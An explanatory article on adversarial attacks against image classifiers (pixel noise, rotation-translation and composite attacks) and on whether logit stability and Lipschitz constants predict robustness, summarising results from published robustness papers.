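# Logit stability under input transformations and robustness to composite attacks

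## What are pixel attacks, rotation attacks and composite attacks?

An image classifier, nearly always a neural network today, sorts pictures into a fixed list of classes. For each picture, it computes one score per class, called a logit, and predicts the class with the highest logit. A last step, the softmax, turns the logits into probabilities without changing their order. The margin is the difference between the highest logit and the second highest. If a photograph gets logits of 6.1 for "cat", 4.3 for "dog" and less for every other class, the margin is 1.8. The predicted label changes if altering the photograph makes another class's logit higher than the one for "cat".

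An adversarial example is a picture that someone has deliberately altered so that the classifier gets it wrong while a human still sees the same thing. Most research deals with faint noise added to the pixels, but rotating the picture a little or shifting it sideways also works, and an attacker can combine the two by rotating the picture first and then adding noise. Rowe, Thérien and colleagues (2022) studied this combination in *A Closer Look at Robustness to L-infinity and Spatial Perturbations*, and the network that was most robust to it also had unusually stable logits when they rotated and shifted its input. Whether stable logits predict this kind of robustness depends a good deal on which changes the attacker is allowed to make and how thoroughly researchers have searched for the worst case.

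### What each attacker may do

Most of the experiments use CIFAR-10, a collection of colour photographs of 32 by 32 pixels in ten classes. Write $x$ for a picture whose colour values run from 0 to 1, $y$ for its true class, and $A(x)$ for the set of pictures into which an attacker may turn $x$. Robust accuracy is the share of test images that the classifier gets right for every member of that set:

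$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\mathbf{1}\big[\text{label}(x')=y_i\ \text{ for all } x'\in A(x_i)\big]$$

A pixel attack changes each colour value by at most a budget $\epsilon$:

$$A_{\text{pixel}}(x)=\{x+\Delta:\ \|\Delta\|_\infty\le\epsilon\}$$

$\|\Delta\|_\infty$ is the largest change to any single pixel value. The usual budget on CIFAR-10 is $\epsilon=0.031$, or about 8 steps on the 255-step scale of an ordinary image file. People call the set of images within this budget a ball around $x$, though geometrically it is a cube.

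An RT transformation (rotation, then translation) turns the picture by an angle $\theta$ about its centre and then shifts it by $\delta_x$ pixels horizontally and $\delta_y$ vertically. A pixel at position $(u,v)$, counted from the centre, moves to

$$\begin{pmatrix}u'\\v'\end{pmatrix}=\begin{pmatrix}\cos\theta&-\sin\theta\\\sin\theta&\cos\theta\end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix}u\\v\end{pmatrix}+\begin{pmatrix}\delta_x\\\delta_y\end{pmatrix}$$

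The new positions rarely land on whole pixels, so the software blends neighbouring values (bilinear interpolation). With $T$ for this whole operation, the RT attacker's set is

$$A_{\text{RT}}(x)=\{T(x;\theta,\delta_x,\delta_y):\ |\theta|\le30^\circ,\ |\delta_x|\le3,\ |\delta_y|\le3\}$$

Engstrom, Tran and colleagues (2017) set the limits of 30 degrees and 3 pixels in *Exploring the Landscape of Spatial Robustness*, and Rowe and colleagues kept them.

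There are two ways to put these attackers together. A union attacker may choose, picture by picture, whichever of the two does more harm, but must then stick to it. A composite attacker transforms the picture and adds noise to the result:

$$A_{\text{union}}(x)=A_{\text{pixel}}(x)\cup A_{\text{RT}}(x)$$

$$A_{\text{comp}}(x)=\{T(x;\theta,\delta_x,\delta_y)+\Delta:\ |\theta|\le30^\circ,\ |\delta_x|,|\delta_y|\le3,\ \|\Delta\|_\infty\le\epsilon\}$$

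A composite attack reduces to a pixel attack when the angle and shifts are zero, and to an RT attack when $\Delta$ is zero. The composite set therefore contains the union set, so true robust accuracy against the composite set cannot be higher than against the union set. The size of any gap has to be measured experimentally.

A rotation that looks small to a person can far exceed the limit for a pixel attack, because that limit applies to the pixel that changes most. Where a black region borders a white one, a shift of a single pixel changes some values by the full range of 1, about 32 times the limit. Rotation moves pixels further the farther they are from the centre, so a 30-degree turn moves a corner pixel of a CIFAR-10 picture by about 11 pixels. Rowe and colleagues compared every picture in the CIFAR-10 test set with a scaled, rotated and shifted copy. No pair was close enough to count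 as a permitted pixel perturbation, whether they measured the largest change or used two other common distances. A network that resists every pixel attack around the upright picture is therefore not guaranteed to classify the rotated one correctly. The composite set contains every picture within the pixel limit of any transformed copy, and most of those copies are far from the original.

### How to search for the worst picture

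Nobody can try every member of a pixel ball in 3,072 dimensions (32 × 32 pixels with three colours each). The standard search is projected gradient descent, PGD for short, which Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, made the basis of both attack and defence. The attacker starts at a random point in the ball and computes the gradient of the loss $L$, a number that is large when the network gives the true class a low probability. Each colour value then moves one small step $\alpha$ in the direction that raises the loss, and the operator $\Pi$ pulls back any value that has left the ball:

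$$x^{t+1}=\Pi\big(x^{t}+\alpha\,\operatorname{sign}(\nabla_x L(x^{t},y))\big)$$

PGD searches for a local maximum of the loss, and it could easily stop at a low one. Mądry and colleagues restarted the search 100,000 times from random points around individual images. The maxima it reached were far apart but had nearly the same loss, with no extreme outliers, which suggests that it hardly matters which one an attacker finds. This pattern is empirical and unproven, but it has held up well enough for PGD with random restarts to become what *Robust Deep Prototype Classifiers via Lipschitz Training* (2026) calls the standard reference attack for pixel robustness. For published comparisons, researchers mostly use AutoAttack, an ensemble of four attacks that needs no manual tuning.

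An attack can fail to find an adversarial example even when one exists, so robust accuracy measured with an attack is an upper bound on the true value. Weaker attacks give higher estimates.

For rotations this caution matters far more. An RT attacker chooses only three numbers, $\theta$, $\delta_x$ and $\delta_y$, so the search looks easier. Engstrom and colleagues ran it as gradient ascent on these numbers, with 200 steps per picture. They also tried two cruder methods. In worst-of-10, the attacker draws ten random transformations and keeps the one on which the network does worst. In grid search, the attacker tries 775 combinations of 31 angles and 5 shifts in each direction, and succeeds if any of them fools the network. MNIST is a set of handwritten digits, and ImageNet is a large set of web photographs. On networks with ordinary training, the accuracies (in per cent) were as follows:

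| Attack | CIFAR-10 | ImageNet | MNIST |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 92.62 | 75.96 | 99.31 |
| One random transformation | 60.93 | 63.39 | 94.23 |
| Gradient search | 62.69 | 63.12 | 79.84 |
| Worst-of-10 | 20.13 | 47.83 | 73.32 |
| Grid search | 2.80 | 31.42 | 26.02 |

Testing the CIFAR-10 network with the gradient attack alone would have given a robust accuracy of 62.7%, when the actual figure was below 3%. On CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, 200 gradient steps reduced accuracy about as much as a single random transformation, so the gradient contributed almost nothing.

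Following the gradient usually fails to find rotations and shifts that fool a network because of the shape of the loss. When Engstrom and colleagues plotted the loss against angle and shift, they found many local peaks, most of them low, and on MNIST wide flat stretches where the gradient gives no direction. Unlike peaks in pixel space, which are about equally high, these vary in height, so an attacker who climbs the nearest one usually reaches a transformation that the network still classifies correctly. The angles that fool a network also don't form one continuous range. It may classify an image correctly at 10 degrees, misclassify it at 14 and classify it correctly again at 18. Engstrom and colleagues also ruled out the explanation that the transformations work simply by cutting off part of the object. With a black border wide enough to keep the entire image in view, grid search still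 reduced CIFAR-10 accuracy from 91.8% to 6.6%.

Even a grid search misses the transformations between its points. Their grid has steps of 2 degrees and 1.5 pixels. Rowe and colleagues used 12 angles instead of 31, which widens the angle steps to more than 5 degrees and weakens the attack, so RT accuracies from the two studies are not directly comparable.

Newer networks have only partly overcome this problem. Michaeli and Soudry (2025), in *Alias-Free ViT*, ran a grid search over shifts, without rotation, against recent vision transformers on ImageNet. Accuracy fell from 70.4% to 50.9% for a small model and from 82.0% to 70.9% for a larger one. Their own redesign, which removes the distortions that arise when a network samples an image too coarsely, lost less than one point. The shifts in that test were cyclic, meaning that whatever leaves the picture on one side comes back on the other,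 which does not happen with real cameras. With realistic shifts, Shifman and Weiss (2024), in *Lost in Translation*, found that moving the picture by one pixel markedly changed the internal representation of about 40% of test images in large modern models such as OpenCLIP and DINOv2.

### Combining the attacks

A composite attacker has to choose three transformation parameters and thousands of pixel changes together. In practice, researchers chain the two searches. Engstrom and colleagues combined PGD with random transformations and with a grid search, at a range of noise budgets. The accuracy lost to the combined attack was roughly the sum of the losses from the transformation and the noise, though this can only hold until accuracy reaches zero. They took this as a sign that the two weaknesses are largely separate, and added that the networks they had trained against pixel noise were no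 safer from rotation. They read the additive pattern off plotted curves for a few networks, so it is only a rough description and may not hold for others.

Rowe and colleagues used a chain called Worst-on-Worst, which needs less computation. The attacker first finds the most harmful transformation, then runs the pixel attack on only that transformed picture. They acknowledge assuming that the transformation that does the most harm by itself is also the best starting point for noise. A picture that the network still reads correctly after a 12-degree turn, but by a small margin, could be a better target. If so, the true composite accuracies are lower than the reported ones.

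The first systematic treatment of combined attacks had given the attacker less freedom. Tramèr and Boneh (2019), in *Adversarial Training and Robustness for Multiple Perturbations*, defined the union attacker and then a mixed attacker, who splits one budget between the two attacks. If a share $s$ goes to the transformation, the noise gets the remaining $1-s$:

$$A_{\text{mixed}}(x)=\bigcup_{0\le s\le1}\{T(x;\theta,\delta_x,\delta_y)+\Delta:\ |\theta|\le30s^\circ,\ |\delta_x|,|\delta_y|\le3s,\ \|\Delta\|_\infty\le(1-s)\epsilon\}$$

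An even split allows 15 degrees, 1.5 pixels and half the noise. The full composite attacker gets 30 degrees, 3 pixels and all the noise at once. The mixed set therefore contains every attack available to the union attacker, and the composite set contains the mixed set.

Tramèr and Boneh proved that splitting a budget between two kinds of plain noise gains the attacker nothing against a linear classifier. In such a classifier the harm from noise grows in proportion to its size, so if one kind can lower the score by at most $a$ and the other by at most $b$, giving a fraction $s$ of the budget to the first and the rest to the second lowers it by at most $sa+(1-s)b$, which never exceeds the larger of $a$ and $b$. This argument fails for rotation, because its harm need not be proportional to the angle. If 10 degrees already do most of the damage that 30 would do, the attacker still has two thirds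 of the noise budget left. Tramèr and Boneh proved, in a simple statistical model and under mild conditions on the classifier's weights, that mixing noise with rotation is strictly stronger than the union, and their experiments showed the same. For networks trained on whichever of the two attacks hurt more for each picture, accuracy on CIFAR-10 was 65.7% against the union attacker and 56.0% against the mixed one, and on MNIST it fell from 83.8% to 62.6%. The CIFAR-10 runs used a noise budget of 4/255, half the usual 0.031, so those accuracies are higher than they would be at the full budget.

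Rowe and colleagues object that the shared budget limits the attacker for no good reason. To a human, a rotated picture with noise looks just like the same rotated picture without it, so rotation should not use up any of the noise allowance. This seems right, because nothing suggests that rotation and pixel noise draw on a single stock of visible distortion, which is what would justify a shared budget. The mixed attacker still gives a useful lower limit on the damage. If a combination restricted by the shared budget lowers accuracy by ten points, the full combination lowers it by at least as much, and in the 2022 experiments the drop from union to composite was often far larger.

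Some papers use "composite" more broadly. In *Towards Compositional Adversarial Robustness*, Hsiung, Tsai and colleagues (2022) chain changes of hue, saturation, brightness, contrast and rotation with pixel noise, and their attack also searches for the most harmful order. Order also matters with only RT and noise. If the noise is added before the rotation, interpolation averages neighbouring pixels and probably blurs some of it away, so an attacker would naturally transform first.

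### Training against an attack

The most widely used defence is adversarial training, which builds the attack into the learning. Ordinary training adjusts the network $f$ to make the average loss on the training pictures small. Mądry and colleagues replaced each picture by the worst one the attacker can reach:

$$\min_f\ \mathbb{E}\Big[\max_{x'\in A(x)}L(f(x'),y)\Big]$$

Each training step runs PGD against the current network and then updates the network on the altered pictures. A CIFAR-10 network trained this way kept 46% accuracy against the strongest attacks it was tested on. Robust accuracy has improved considerably since then. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) reports that the best model on the public leaderboard RobustBench has 75.28% robust accuracy under AutoAttack at a budget of 8/255, and 93.6% accuracy on untouched pictures. The 98 models in that category averaged 53.4% robust accuracy,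 and on untouched pictures they were on average 7.6 points less accurate than ordinary networks of the same or similar design.

TRADES, the method behind the networks in the 2022 study, makes that price adjustable. Zhang, Xing and colleagues (2019), in *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy*, started from a simple piece of bookkeeping. A picture counts against robust accuracy either because the network misreads it to begin with, or because the network reads it correctly but some allowed change would carry it across the decision boundary, the surface where the predicted label changes. Robust error is the sum of these two shares, and TRADES gives each its own term:

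$$\min_f\ \mathbb{E}\Big[L(f(x),y)+\beta\max_{x'\in A(x)}L(f(x),f(x'))\Big]$$

The first term asks for the right answer on the untouched picture. The other compares the network's output on the attacked picture with its output on the untouched one, and the true label does not appear in it. It penalises movement, whether or not the movement leads to a mistake. (One practical wrinkle: at $x'=x$ the two outputs agree and the gradient is zero, so the inner search has to start from a slightly jittered copy of the picture or it would never get going.)

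The weight $\beta$ sets how much the penalty counts relative to the rest of the loss. A very large $\beta$ pushes the network towards giving every picture the same scores, which would remove the penalty but make the network useless. Zhang and colleagues, who write $1/\lambda$ for $\beta$, measured its effect on a mid-sized CIFAR-10 network under a 20-step PGD attack with $\epsilon=0.031$. The network had 91.3% accuracy on untouched pictures and 26.5% under attack at $\beta=0.1$, 87.0% and 44.7% at $\beta=1$, and 81.7% and 50.6% at $\beta=5$. Most of the gain in robustness comes by $\beta=1$, while accuracy on untouched pictures keeps falling. With a larger network and $\beta=6$, they reached 84.9% and 56.6%, compared with 87.3% and 47.0% for the adversarial training of Mądry and colleagues under the same kind of attack.

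$A(x)$ in the formula need not be a set of pixel perturbations. Rowe and colleagues use the RT set, the union set and the composite set instead, with worst-of-10 as the inner search for rotations because a full grid search would be far too slow during training. With the RT set, the penalty directly penalizes changes in the output when the image is rotated. However, it applies to the output after the softmax, and adding the same number to all ten logits does not change the probabilities, so TRADES constrains the differences between logits but not their common level.

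## How is the stability of logits under a transformation measured?

To measure stability for one picture and one rotation, researchers run the network on the picture and its rotated copy, subtract one list of logits from the other, and measure the length of the difference. Combining thousands of these differences into a single number for a network is harder. Researchers have made quite different choices in doing this, and some of those choices change which network looks stable.

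### The Lipschitz constant

The standard measure of how strongly a function reacts to its input is its Lipschitz constant. Write $f(x)$ for the vector of logits. Take two inputs, divide the change in the output by the change in the input, and look for the pair that makes this ratio largest:

$$L=\sup_{u\ne v}\frac{\|f(u)-f(v)\|_q}{\|u-v\|_p}$$

This is the global Lipschitz constant. The letters $p$ and $q$ each denote a way of measuring length: $\ell_2$ is straight-line distance, $\ell_1$ adds up the absolute changes, and $\ell_\infty$ takes the largest single change. *Lipschitz Continuity in Deep Learning*, a survey by Luo, McDermott and O'Riordan (2026), uses $\ell_2$ for both unless otherwise stated. For a smooth function with a single output, the constant is the steepest slope anywhere, which is the maximum length of the gradient.

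A global constant covers every pair of inputs, including pairs of random static that no camera would produce. A network could be very steep there and quite gentle around real photographs. The local constant keeps one picture $x$ fixed and allows only comparisons within a distance $r$ of it:

$$L_r(x)=\sup_{0<\|x'-x\|\le r}\frac{\|f(x')-f(x)\|}{\|x'-x\|}$$

*A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness* (Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues, 2020) defines stability as a limit on each logit, which may change by no more than $L$ times the distance between the original and transformed inputs.

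Neither version suits rotations very well. The global constant does cover rotated copies, since a rotated picture is still a picture, but it also covers everything else. The local constant misses them if $r$ is the usual pixel budget, because rotated copies lie far outside it. So it makes sense to compare $x$ only with its own transformed copies:

$$L_{\text{RT}}(x)=\sup_{|\theta|\le30^\circ,\ |\delta_x|,|\delta_y|\le3}\frac{\|f(T(x;\theta,\delta_x,\delta_y))-f(x)\|_2}{D}$$

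$D$ is the size of the transformation, and there is no agreed way to measure it. The original image is excluded because $D$ would be zero there.

### What to divide by

$D$ can be the pixel distance between the two pictures, or the size of the transformation parameter, such as the angle. One can also leave out the denominator and report only the change in the logits.

Suppose the logits move by an $\ell_2$ distance of 2 on two occasions. On one, somebody turned the picture by 20 degrees, which moved it an $\ell_2$ distance of 10 in pixel space and changed the most affected colour value by 0.8. On the other, a pixel attack with $\epsilon=0.031$ moved all 3,072 colour values by the full budget, an $\ell_2$ distance of $0.031\times\sqrt{3072}\approx1.72$. The same logit change then gives these numbers:

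| Divide by | Rotation | Pixel attack |
|---|---|---|
| $\ell_2$ pixel distance | 0.2 | 1.16 |
| Largest single pixel change ($\ell_\infty$) | 2.5 | 64.5 |
| Angle in degrees | 0.1 | undefined |
| Nothing | 2 | 2 |

The network is almost six times as stable under rotation as under the pixel attack if judged by the top row, but equally stable under both if judged by the bottom row.

Another drawback of pixel distance for rotations is that it depends on the image's content. Rotating a photograph of a plane in a clear sky changes few colour values by much, while rotating a photograph of a zebra changes many. If the logits move equally far in both cases, the zebra photograph gets a lower ratio of logit change to pixel distance, even though the angle is the same. Dividing by the angle instead avoids this problem, but if the transformations also include shifts, one needs a way to convert between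 degrees and pixels.

Yang and colleagues divide the $\ell_1$ change in the output by the $\ell_\infty$ change in the image, take the largest ratio they can find near each image, and average over images. Their CIFAR-10 networks score between about 8 and 426. Multiplied by the budget of 0.031, those scores correspond to total output changes of at most about 0.25 and 13, so a "Lipschitz constant" in the hundreds need not mean a very large change in the output. To detect tampered images, *A Few Large Shifts* (Yun, Masukawa and colleagues, 2025) transforms the image slightly and divides the change in the softmax probabilities by the change in the network's internal features. The score is high when the prediction changes a lot but the features in the layers before it hardly change. None of these numbers can be compared with another without first converting the units.

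### When the label has to stay the same

The size of a logit change matters mostly because a large enough change can alter the predicted label. A short calculation gives the size required.

Let $y$ be the predicted class, $j$ any rival class, and $a_i$ the change in logit $i$ when $x$ becomes $x'$. The gap between $y$ and $j$ shrinks by at most $|a_y|+|a_j|$. Two numbers with a given combined $\ell_2$ length have the largest sum when they are equal, so

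$$|a_y|+|a_j|\le\sqrt2\,\sqrt{a_y^2+a_j^2}\le\sqrt2\,\|f(x')-f(x)\|_2$$

The margin $m(x)$ is the smallest of these gaps. Therefore the prediction cannot change as long as

$$\|f(x')-f(x)\|_2<\frac{m(x)}{\sqrt2}$$

The photograph has a logit of 6.1 for "cat" and 4.3 for "dog", so its margin is 1.8. The smallest change that closes this margin lowers "cat" by 0.9 and raises "dog" by 0.9, and has a length of about 1.27. Any shorter change can't overturn the prediction, while a longer one may or may not. For example, if all ten logits rise by 0.63, the change has a length of about 2, but the order of the logits stays the same.

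Tsuzuku, Sato and Sugiyama (2018), in *Lipschitz-Margin Training*, proved that if the logits have Lipschitz constant $L$, meaning they move by at most $L$ times the $\ell_2$ distance in pixel space, then no perturbation shorter than $m(x)/(\sqrt2L)$ can change the label. The factor $\sqrt2$ is specific to the $\ell_2$ norm. *Estimating Neural Network Robustness via Lipschitz Constant and Architecture Sensitivity* (2024) gives the general factor as $2^{(p-1)/p}$ when the same $\ell_p$ norm applies to pictures and logits. The factor is 2 for $\ell_\infty$, because two logits can each move by the full amount at once, and 1 for $\ell_1$, because the sizes of their moves can add up to at most that amount.

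For rotations, the version without $L$ is more convenient because it compares the logit change directly with the margin. Dividing by a pixel distance would only mean multiplying by it again later. The logit change alone is therefore a good measure for determining whether the label changes, as long as the margin is reported with it.

The margin is needed because the scale of the logits is arbitrary. Multiplying the last layer's weights and biases by 10 makes every logit, every logit change and the Lipschitz constant ten times as large. The softmax probabilities become more extreme, but the order of the logits stays the same for every input, so the network makes the same predictions and the same mistakes under every attack. Shrinking the last layer can therefore make a network look arbitrarily stable without changing its predictions.

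One quantity that this trick leaves alone is

$$s(x)=\frac{\sqrt2\,\|f(T(x;\theta,\delta_x,\delta_y))-f(x)\|_2}{m(x)}$$

If $s$ is below 1, the transformation cannot change the predicted label. A rotation that moves the logits by 0.5 gives $s=0.24$ when the margin is 3, and $s=1.77$ when the margin is 0.4.

A network that gives every picture the same logits has a Lipschitz constant of zero but is useless. Training can produce such a network. Tsuzuku and colleagues point out that constant functions become the best solution to their training objective if the required safe distance is too large. A very large $\beta$ has a similar effect in TRADES.

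### How Rowe and colleagues measured it

Rowe and colleagues measured logit stability to find out why one of their networks did so much better than the others against composite attacks. They went about it as follows:

1. They took a batch of 128 CIFAR-10 images and computed $f(I)$ for each image $I$.
2. They transformed the images with the grid from their RT attack: 12 angles, 5 horizontal shifts and 5 vertical shifts, or 300 combinations.
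3. In one version of the measurement, the transformed image was the final image $I'$. In the other, they first ran ten steps of PGD on it, which they describe as a weak composite attack.
4. They computed $\|f(I)-f(I')\|_2$ for each image and plotted the median over the batch against $|\theta|+|\delta_x|+|\delta_y|$.

The paper's formula has no denominator, so it gives the logit change itself. But the text and captions describe the plotted values as Lipschitz constants, and the paper defines stability as a small Lipschitz constant over the range of transformations. The most robust network has a median of about 0.02 across the whole range. If this is a logit change, any picture at the median with a margin above 0.03 keeps its label. If it is a ratio per unit of the horizontal axis, which runs up to 36, the strongest transformations move the logits by 0.72, and the margin has to be above 1.02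 to guarantee that the label stays the same. The plots don't include the margins, so they don't show how many pictures are safe under either reading.

It isn't certain that $f$ means logits. Rowe and colleagues describe their training loss as the KL divergence "between the logits" of two images, but KL divergence compares probability distributions, so they seem to use the word loosely. A value of 0.02 also looks small for raw logits under a 30-degree rotation, though this is only a guess based on typical logit sizes. If the outputs were softmax probabilities, the measurement would make the logits of confident networks look more stable than they are. For example, if a two-class network's logits go from 12 and 2 to 10 and 4, the logits move by 2.83, but the probability of the leading class only falls from 0.99995 to 0.9975, and the probability vector moves by 0.003. Luo and colleagues show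 that the softmax has a Lipschitz constant of exactly ½, so probabilities never move more than half as far as the logits, and in a confident network they can move a thousand times less.

The horizontal axis adds the rotation in degrees to the shifts in pixels. If the 12 angles are evenly spaced from −30 to 30 degrees with both ends included, the smallest are about 2.7 and 8.2 degrees on either side, and every picture in the grid is rotated. A turn of 8.2 degrees without a shift then sits at 8.2 on the axis, close to a turn of 2.7 degrees with the largest shift in both directions, which sits at 8.7. The first leaves the centre of the picture in place and moves the corners by about 3 pixels, while the second moves the centre, and the object with it, by more than 4 pixels. If the angles had been in radians, 30 degrees would have counted for only 0.52 and the shifts would have dominated the axis.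 A curve that rises or stays flat along this axis therefore gives little indication of whether rotation or translation is responsible.

The median is the biggest problem for predicting robustness, because more than 60 of the 128 images can have logit changes of any size without affecting it. An attacker only cares about the images whose logits change a lot, and can choose a different transformation for each image. Suppose every image has 30 bad transformations out of the 300, spread evenly so that each transformation is bad for a tenth of the images. The median is then small at all 300 points of the plot, but a grid search fools the network on every image.

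The ordinary CIFAR-10 network that Engstrom and colleagues tested still classified most pictures correctly after one random transformation, but a full grid search found a transformation that made it misclassify nearly every picture. To capture this worst case, a stability measure has to take the maximum over transformations for each picture before averaging over pictures, as Yang and colleagues do for pixel perturbations.

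### Why sampling gives only a lower bound

Even with the maximum in the right place, a measured Lipschitz constant either equals the true one or underestimates it by an unknown amount, because the true constant is the largest of infinitely many ratios and a measurement computes only some of them. Yun and colleagues accordingly treat a sudden jump between two neighbouring layers as a lower bound on the local constant there. A large measured ratio proves that the network is unstable at that spot, but a small one doesn't prove stability, since untested inputs may give larger ratios, just as a failed attack doesn't prove that a picture is safe.

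Gradient search gives a tighter lower bound than random sampling. Yang and colleagues follow the gradient of the ratio for ten steps, as PGD follows the gradient of the loss. There is less reason to expect this to work for rotations, where gradient search did poorly as an attack. A grid is probably better there, though it can miss the worst transformation if that lies between grid points.

Multiplying the constants of all the layers also gives an upper limit on the constant of the whole network, because the constant of two consecutive layers is at most the product of their individual constants. This limit is safe but usually very loose, since multiplying the constants amounts to assuming that the direction each layer stretches most is also the direction the next layer stretches most.

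Tsuzuku and colleagues measured how loose the upper limit on the Lipschitz constant is for a small network with ordinary training. The limit was 39.9 times the steepest gradient they could find anywhere, and the true global constant lies between the two. That gradient was only 1.13 times the steepest one they found near individual pictures. They also ran DeepFool, an attack that looks for the shortest perturbation that changes the label. Its perturbations were 1.82 times as long as the safe distance calculated from the gradients near individual pictures. For a network trained to keep the upper limit low, the three ratios fell to 1.42, 1.02 and 1.15. The researchers warn that the gradients they found are "mere lower bounds", so a safe distance calculated from them isn't guaranteed. All of these figures are for $\ell_2$ perturbations of the pixels, not rotations.

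### Counting labels instead

Many researchers avoid the question of units altogether and count how often the predicted label survives. Kamath, Deshpande and colleagues (2020), in *Can we have it all?*, define the rate of invariance for rotations up to $\theta$ degrees as

$$\Pr\big[\text{label}(r(X))=\text{label}(X)\big]$$

where $X$ is a random test picture and $r$ a random rotation between $-\theta$ and $\theta$. They plot it for $\theta$ from 0 to 180 and call the curve the rotation invariance profile of the network. Only the labels have to match. A network that takes a cat for a dog both before and after the rotation counts as invariant on that picture.

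Shift consistency is the same idea for translations. *Shift Invariance Can Reduce Adversarial Robustness* (Singla, Ge et al., 2021) takes the measure from earlier work and describes it both as how often the label stays the same after a random shift and as how often two different shifts of the same picture get the same label. These give different numbers. If a picture keeps its label under 90% of shifts and gets one particular wrong label under the rest, it scores 90% by the first description and, with two independent random shifts, 82% by the second (0.9² + 0.1²).

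Consistency scores can distinguish between networks. Singla and colleagues trained a simple convolutional network on MNIST and varied its circular padding, the strip along each edge that repeats pixels from the opposite side. More padding makes this network more shift-invariant by design, and consistency rose from 18% to 98% as the padding increased from 0 to 28 pixels. But scores from different test set-ups aren't comparable. AlexNet, an early image network, scores 78% on ImageNet and 35% on CIFAR-10. Singla and colleagues also say it isn't clear whether consistency fully captures what they mean by shift invariance.

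Measured stability also depends on the test pictures. *Truly shift-invariant convolutional neural networks* (2020) reports that, on CIFAR-10 pictures with small patches erased, networks that owed their consistency to shifted training pictures or built-in blurring became less consistent as the patches grew, while a network designed to be exactly shift-invariant stayed 100% consistent. A high score on ordinary test pictures may therefore not carry over to altered ones, including those with adversarial noise.

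Label counts have an advantage over logit changes, since rescaling the logits or adding a constant to all of them doesn't affect the counts. But they don't show how close a picture came to changing its label. A rotated cat picture with a margin of 5 and one with a margin of 0.05 both count as unchanged, although a little noise may be enough to change the second one's label to dog. In a composite attack, the noise has to overcome the margin left after the rotation.

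Both counts are also averages over random transformations, so they hide the worst case much as the median does. *Invariance-inducing regularization using worst-case transformations suffices to boost accuracy and spatial robustness* (2019) uses a stricter test, which counts a picture only if the network classifies its most harmful transformation correctly. This is the same measure as RT robust accuracy, and it requires a full search over the transformations of every picture.

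## Does a small Lipschitz constant predict robustness to pixel attacks?

Stability is most likely to predict robustness when it is measured under the same kind of change that the attack makes. A local Lipschitz constant and a pixel attack both involve small changes to pixel values. Proving that an attack must fail requires both the constant and the margin. It is harder to determine whether the constant alone is enough to distinguish robust networks from fragile ones.

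### What separated classes make possible

For each CIFAR-10 test picture, Yang and colleagues first found the nearest training picture of a different class, measuring distance by the largest difference in any colour value. The closest such pair was 0.220 apart, about seven times the usual attack budget of 0.031, so an attacker with that budget can't get even halfway from one picture to the other.

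They then proved that separation of this kind leaves room for a perfect classifier. Suppose that pictures of different classes are always at least $2r$ apart. Give each class $i$ the score

$$s_i(x)=\frac{\text{distance from }x\text{ to the nearest picture of class }i}{r}$$

and predict the class with the lowest score. A cat picture scores 0 for "cat" and at least 2 for everything else. If an attacker moves the picture by some distance, its distance to any class changes by at most that much, so each score has a Lipschitz constant of at most $1/r$. After a move shorter than $r$, the cat score is still below 1 and every other score is above 1. The classifier is therefore right on every picture and robust up to $r$. For CIFAR-10, $r$ can be about 0.105, which gives a constant of about 9.5.

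Huster, Chiang and Chadha (2018), in *Limitations of the Lipschitz constant as a defense against adversarial examples*, had already proved a similar result for two classes, but noted that their function would probably do badly on new pictures because it depends only on the pictures in the data set. Yang and colleagues avoid this problem by measuring the distance to all possible pictures of a class, which nobody has. One NeurIPS reviewer of their paper objected that a practical version would need the whole training set at test time, and that real classes aren't cleanly separated, since lighting varies and objects hide one another. The reviewer raised the score after the researchers explained that they meant the classifier as theory, not for deployment.

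In a control experiment in the paper's appendix, Yang and colleagues gave the CIFAR-10 images random labels. The closest test and training images with different labels were still 0.098 apart. The theorem needs only 0.062 for a budget of 0.031, so it implies that a robust and accurate classifier exists even for random labels. Separation therefore shows that a suitable function exists, but is no evidence that a network could learn it from examples. The researchers did train a network that reached 99.99% robust accuracy on the CIFAR-10 test set, but they trained it on the test images.

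### Constants and robust accuracy in ten networks

Yang and colleagues trained the same network design on CIFAR-10 in ten ways and estimated the average local constant around the test pictures to see what ordinary training achieves. Besides adversarial training and TRADES, they used gradient regularization, which penalizes a steep loss around each picture; local linear regularization, which penalizes a loss that curves there; and robust self-training, which adds the loss on attacked pictures, with a weight $\lambda$, to the ordinary loss. The accuracies below are in per cent, and the rows run from the smallest constant to the largest.

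| Training | Constant | Untouched pictures | PGD, 10 steps | Multi-targeted attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TRADES, $\beta=6$ | 13.05 | 84.46 | 48.58 | 46.05 |
| Robust self-training, $\lambda=0.5$ | 20.67 | 85.11 | 39.58 | 38.17 |
| TRADES, $\beta=3$ | 22.42 | 85.55 | 46.63 | 44.53 |
| Robust self-training, $\lambda=1$ | 23.15 | 84.61 | 40.89 | 39.29 |
| Robust self-training, $\lambda=2$ | 23.80 | 83.87 | 41.75 | 40.06 |
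| Adversarial training | 26.23 | 83.51 | 43.51 | 42.11 |
| TRADES, $\beta=1$ | 28.01 | 84.96 | 43.66 | 42.22 |
| Gradient regularization | 28.53 | 80.74 | 21.32 | 19.15 |
| Local linear regularization | 94.68 | 91.44 | 22.05 | 14.58 |
| Ordinary | 425.71 | 93.81 | 0.00 | 0.00 |

The top and bottom rows fit the theory well, but the middle rows do not. A rank correlation is 1 when two orderings agree completely and 0 when they are unrelated. The rank correlation between a low constant and high PGD accuracy is 0.68 for all ten networks but only 0.11 for the seven that trained on attacked pictures. Seven networks are too few for a precise figure, but there is little sign of a relationship among them. In robust self-training, the constant and the robust accuracy both rise as $\lambda$ increases, which is the opposite of what the theory predicts. Gradient regularization has almost the same constant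 as TRADES with $\beta=1$ but less than half its robust accuracy.

Another reviewer pointed out similar exceptions on other data, where a smaller Lipschitz constant came with lower robust accuracy. In a small MNIST network, TRADES with $\beta=6$ gave the lowest constant, 2.87, and 93.68% robust accuracy, while adversarial training gave 8.84 and 97.21%. On a subset of ImageNet, gradient regularization gave a constant of 887 and 62.14% robust accuracy, while TRADES with $\beta=1$ gave 2,145 and 79.90%. The reviewer did not raise the score after the researchers replied.

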